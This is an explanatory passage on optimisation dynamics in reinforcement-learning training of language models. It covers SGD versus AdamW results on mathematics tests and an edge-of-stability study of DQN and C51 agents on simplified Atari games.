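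This may be why plain SGD works so well here. On a set of mathematics tests, a model with 8 billion weights averaged 55.8 with SGD and 55.6 with AdamW when answers were limited to about 3,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the averages were 70.0 and 69.5. In pretraining, SGD usually does much worse than Adam on such models. Adam can take full-sized steps even when the gradient is small, but this seems to help little when noise dominates the gradient.

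### Tests of the edge of stability in reinforcement learning

The direct tests of the edge of stability in reinforcement learning come from small game-playing agents. *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca, 2023) measured sharpness during training with two algorithms, DQN and C51, on simplified Atari games. Both train a network to predict future reward, using targets that depend partly on the network's own predictions. DQN's loss resembles squared error, and C51 uses cross-entropy.

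| | Fixed set of recorded games | Agent's own games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | sharpness rises to the threshold and fluctuates around it | levels off below the threshold, though the loss becomes less stable |
| C51 | usually stays below the threshold | rises far above it, then falls later in training |

The edge of stability therefore appeared clearly only for DQN on fixed data, the case most like supervised learning. When an agent learns from its own games, each update changes the data for later updates, and with it the loss landscape. The same is true of language models trained with reinforcement learning. But these agents were small, started from random weights and used gradient descent with or without momentum, so they are a poor guide to how a pretrained model behaves under Adam.

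No published work appears to compare sharpness with the stability threshold during reinforcement learning of language models, at any scale. Some papers, such as *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), propose training methods that try to reduce "sharp" updates and report better results, but those results don't show where the threshold lies.

The indirect evidence suggests that the average path in this stage is closer to gradient flow than it is in pretraining. The steps are far shorter, the weights drift in a fairly constant direction, and they seem to avoid the directions in which overshooting is most likely. This makes it less plausible that a single step jumps over a barrier. However, noise dominates individual steps, so any one of them may lower the expected reward.

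All of this evidence comes from research runs and openly published models. A frontier developer could use larger batches and many more steps, and many small steps can still add up to a large change in the weights. Kalra and colleagues note that relative critical sharpness also applies when one of the two losses is a reinforcement-learning objective. A developer with the checkpoints and optimizer states could therefore measure how close each update comes to raising either loss.
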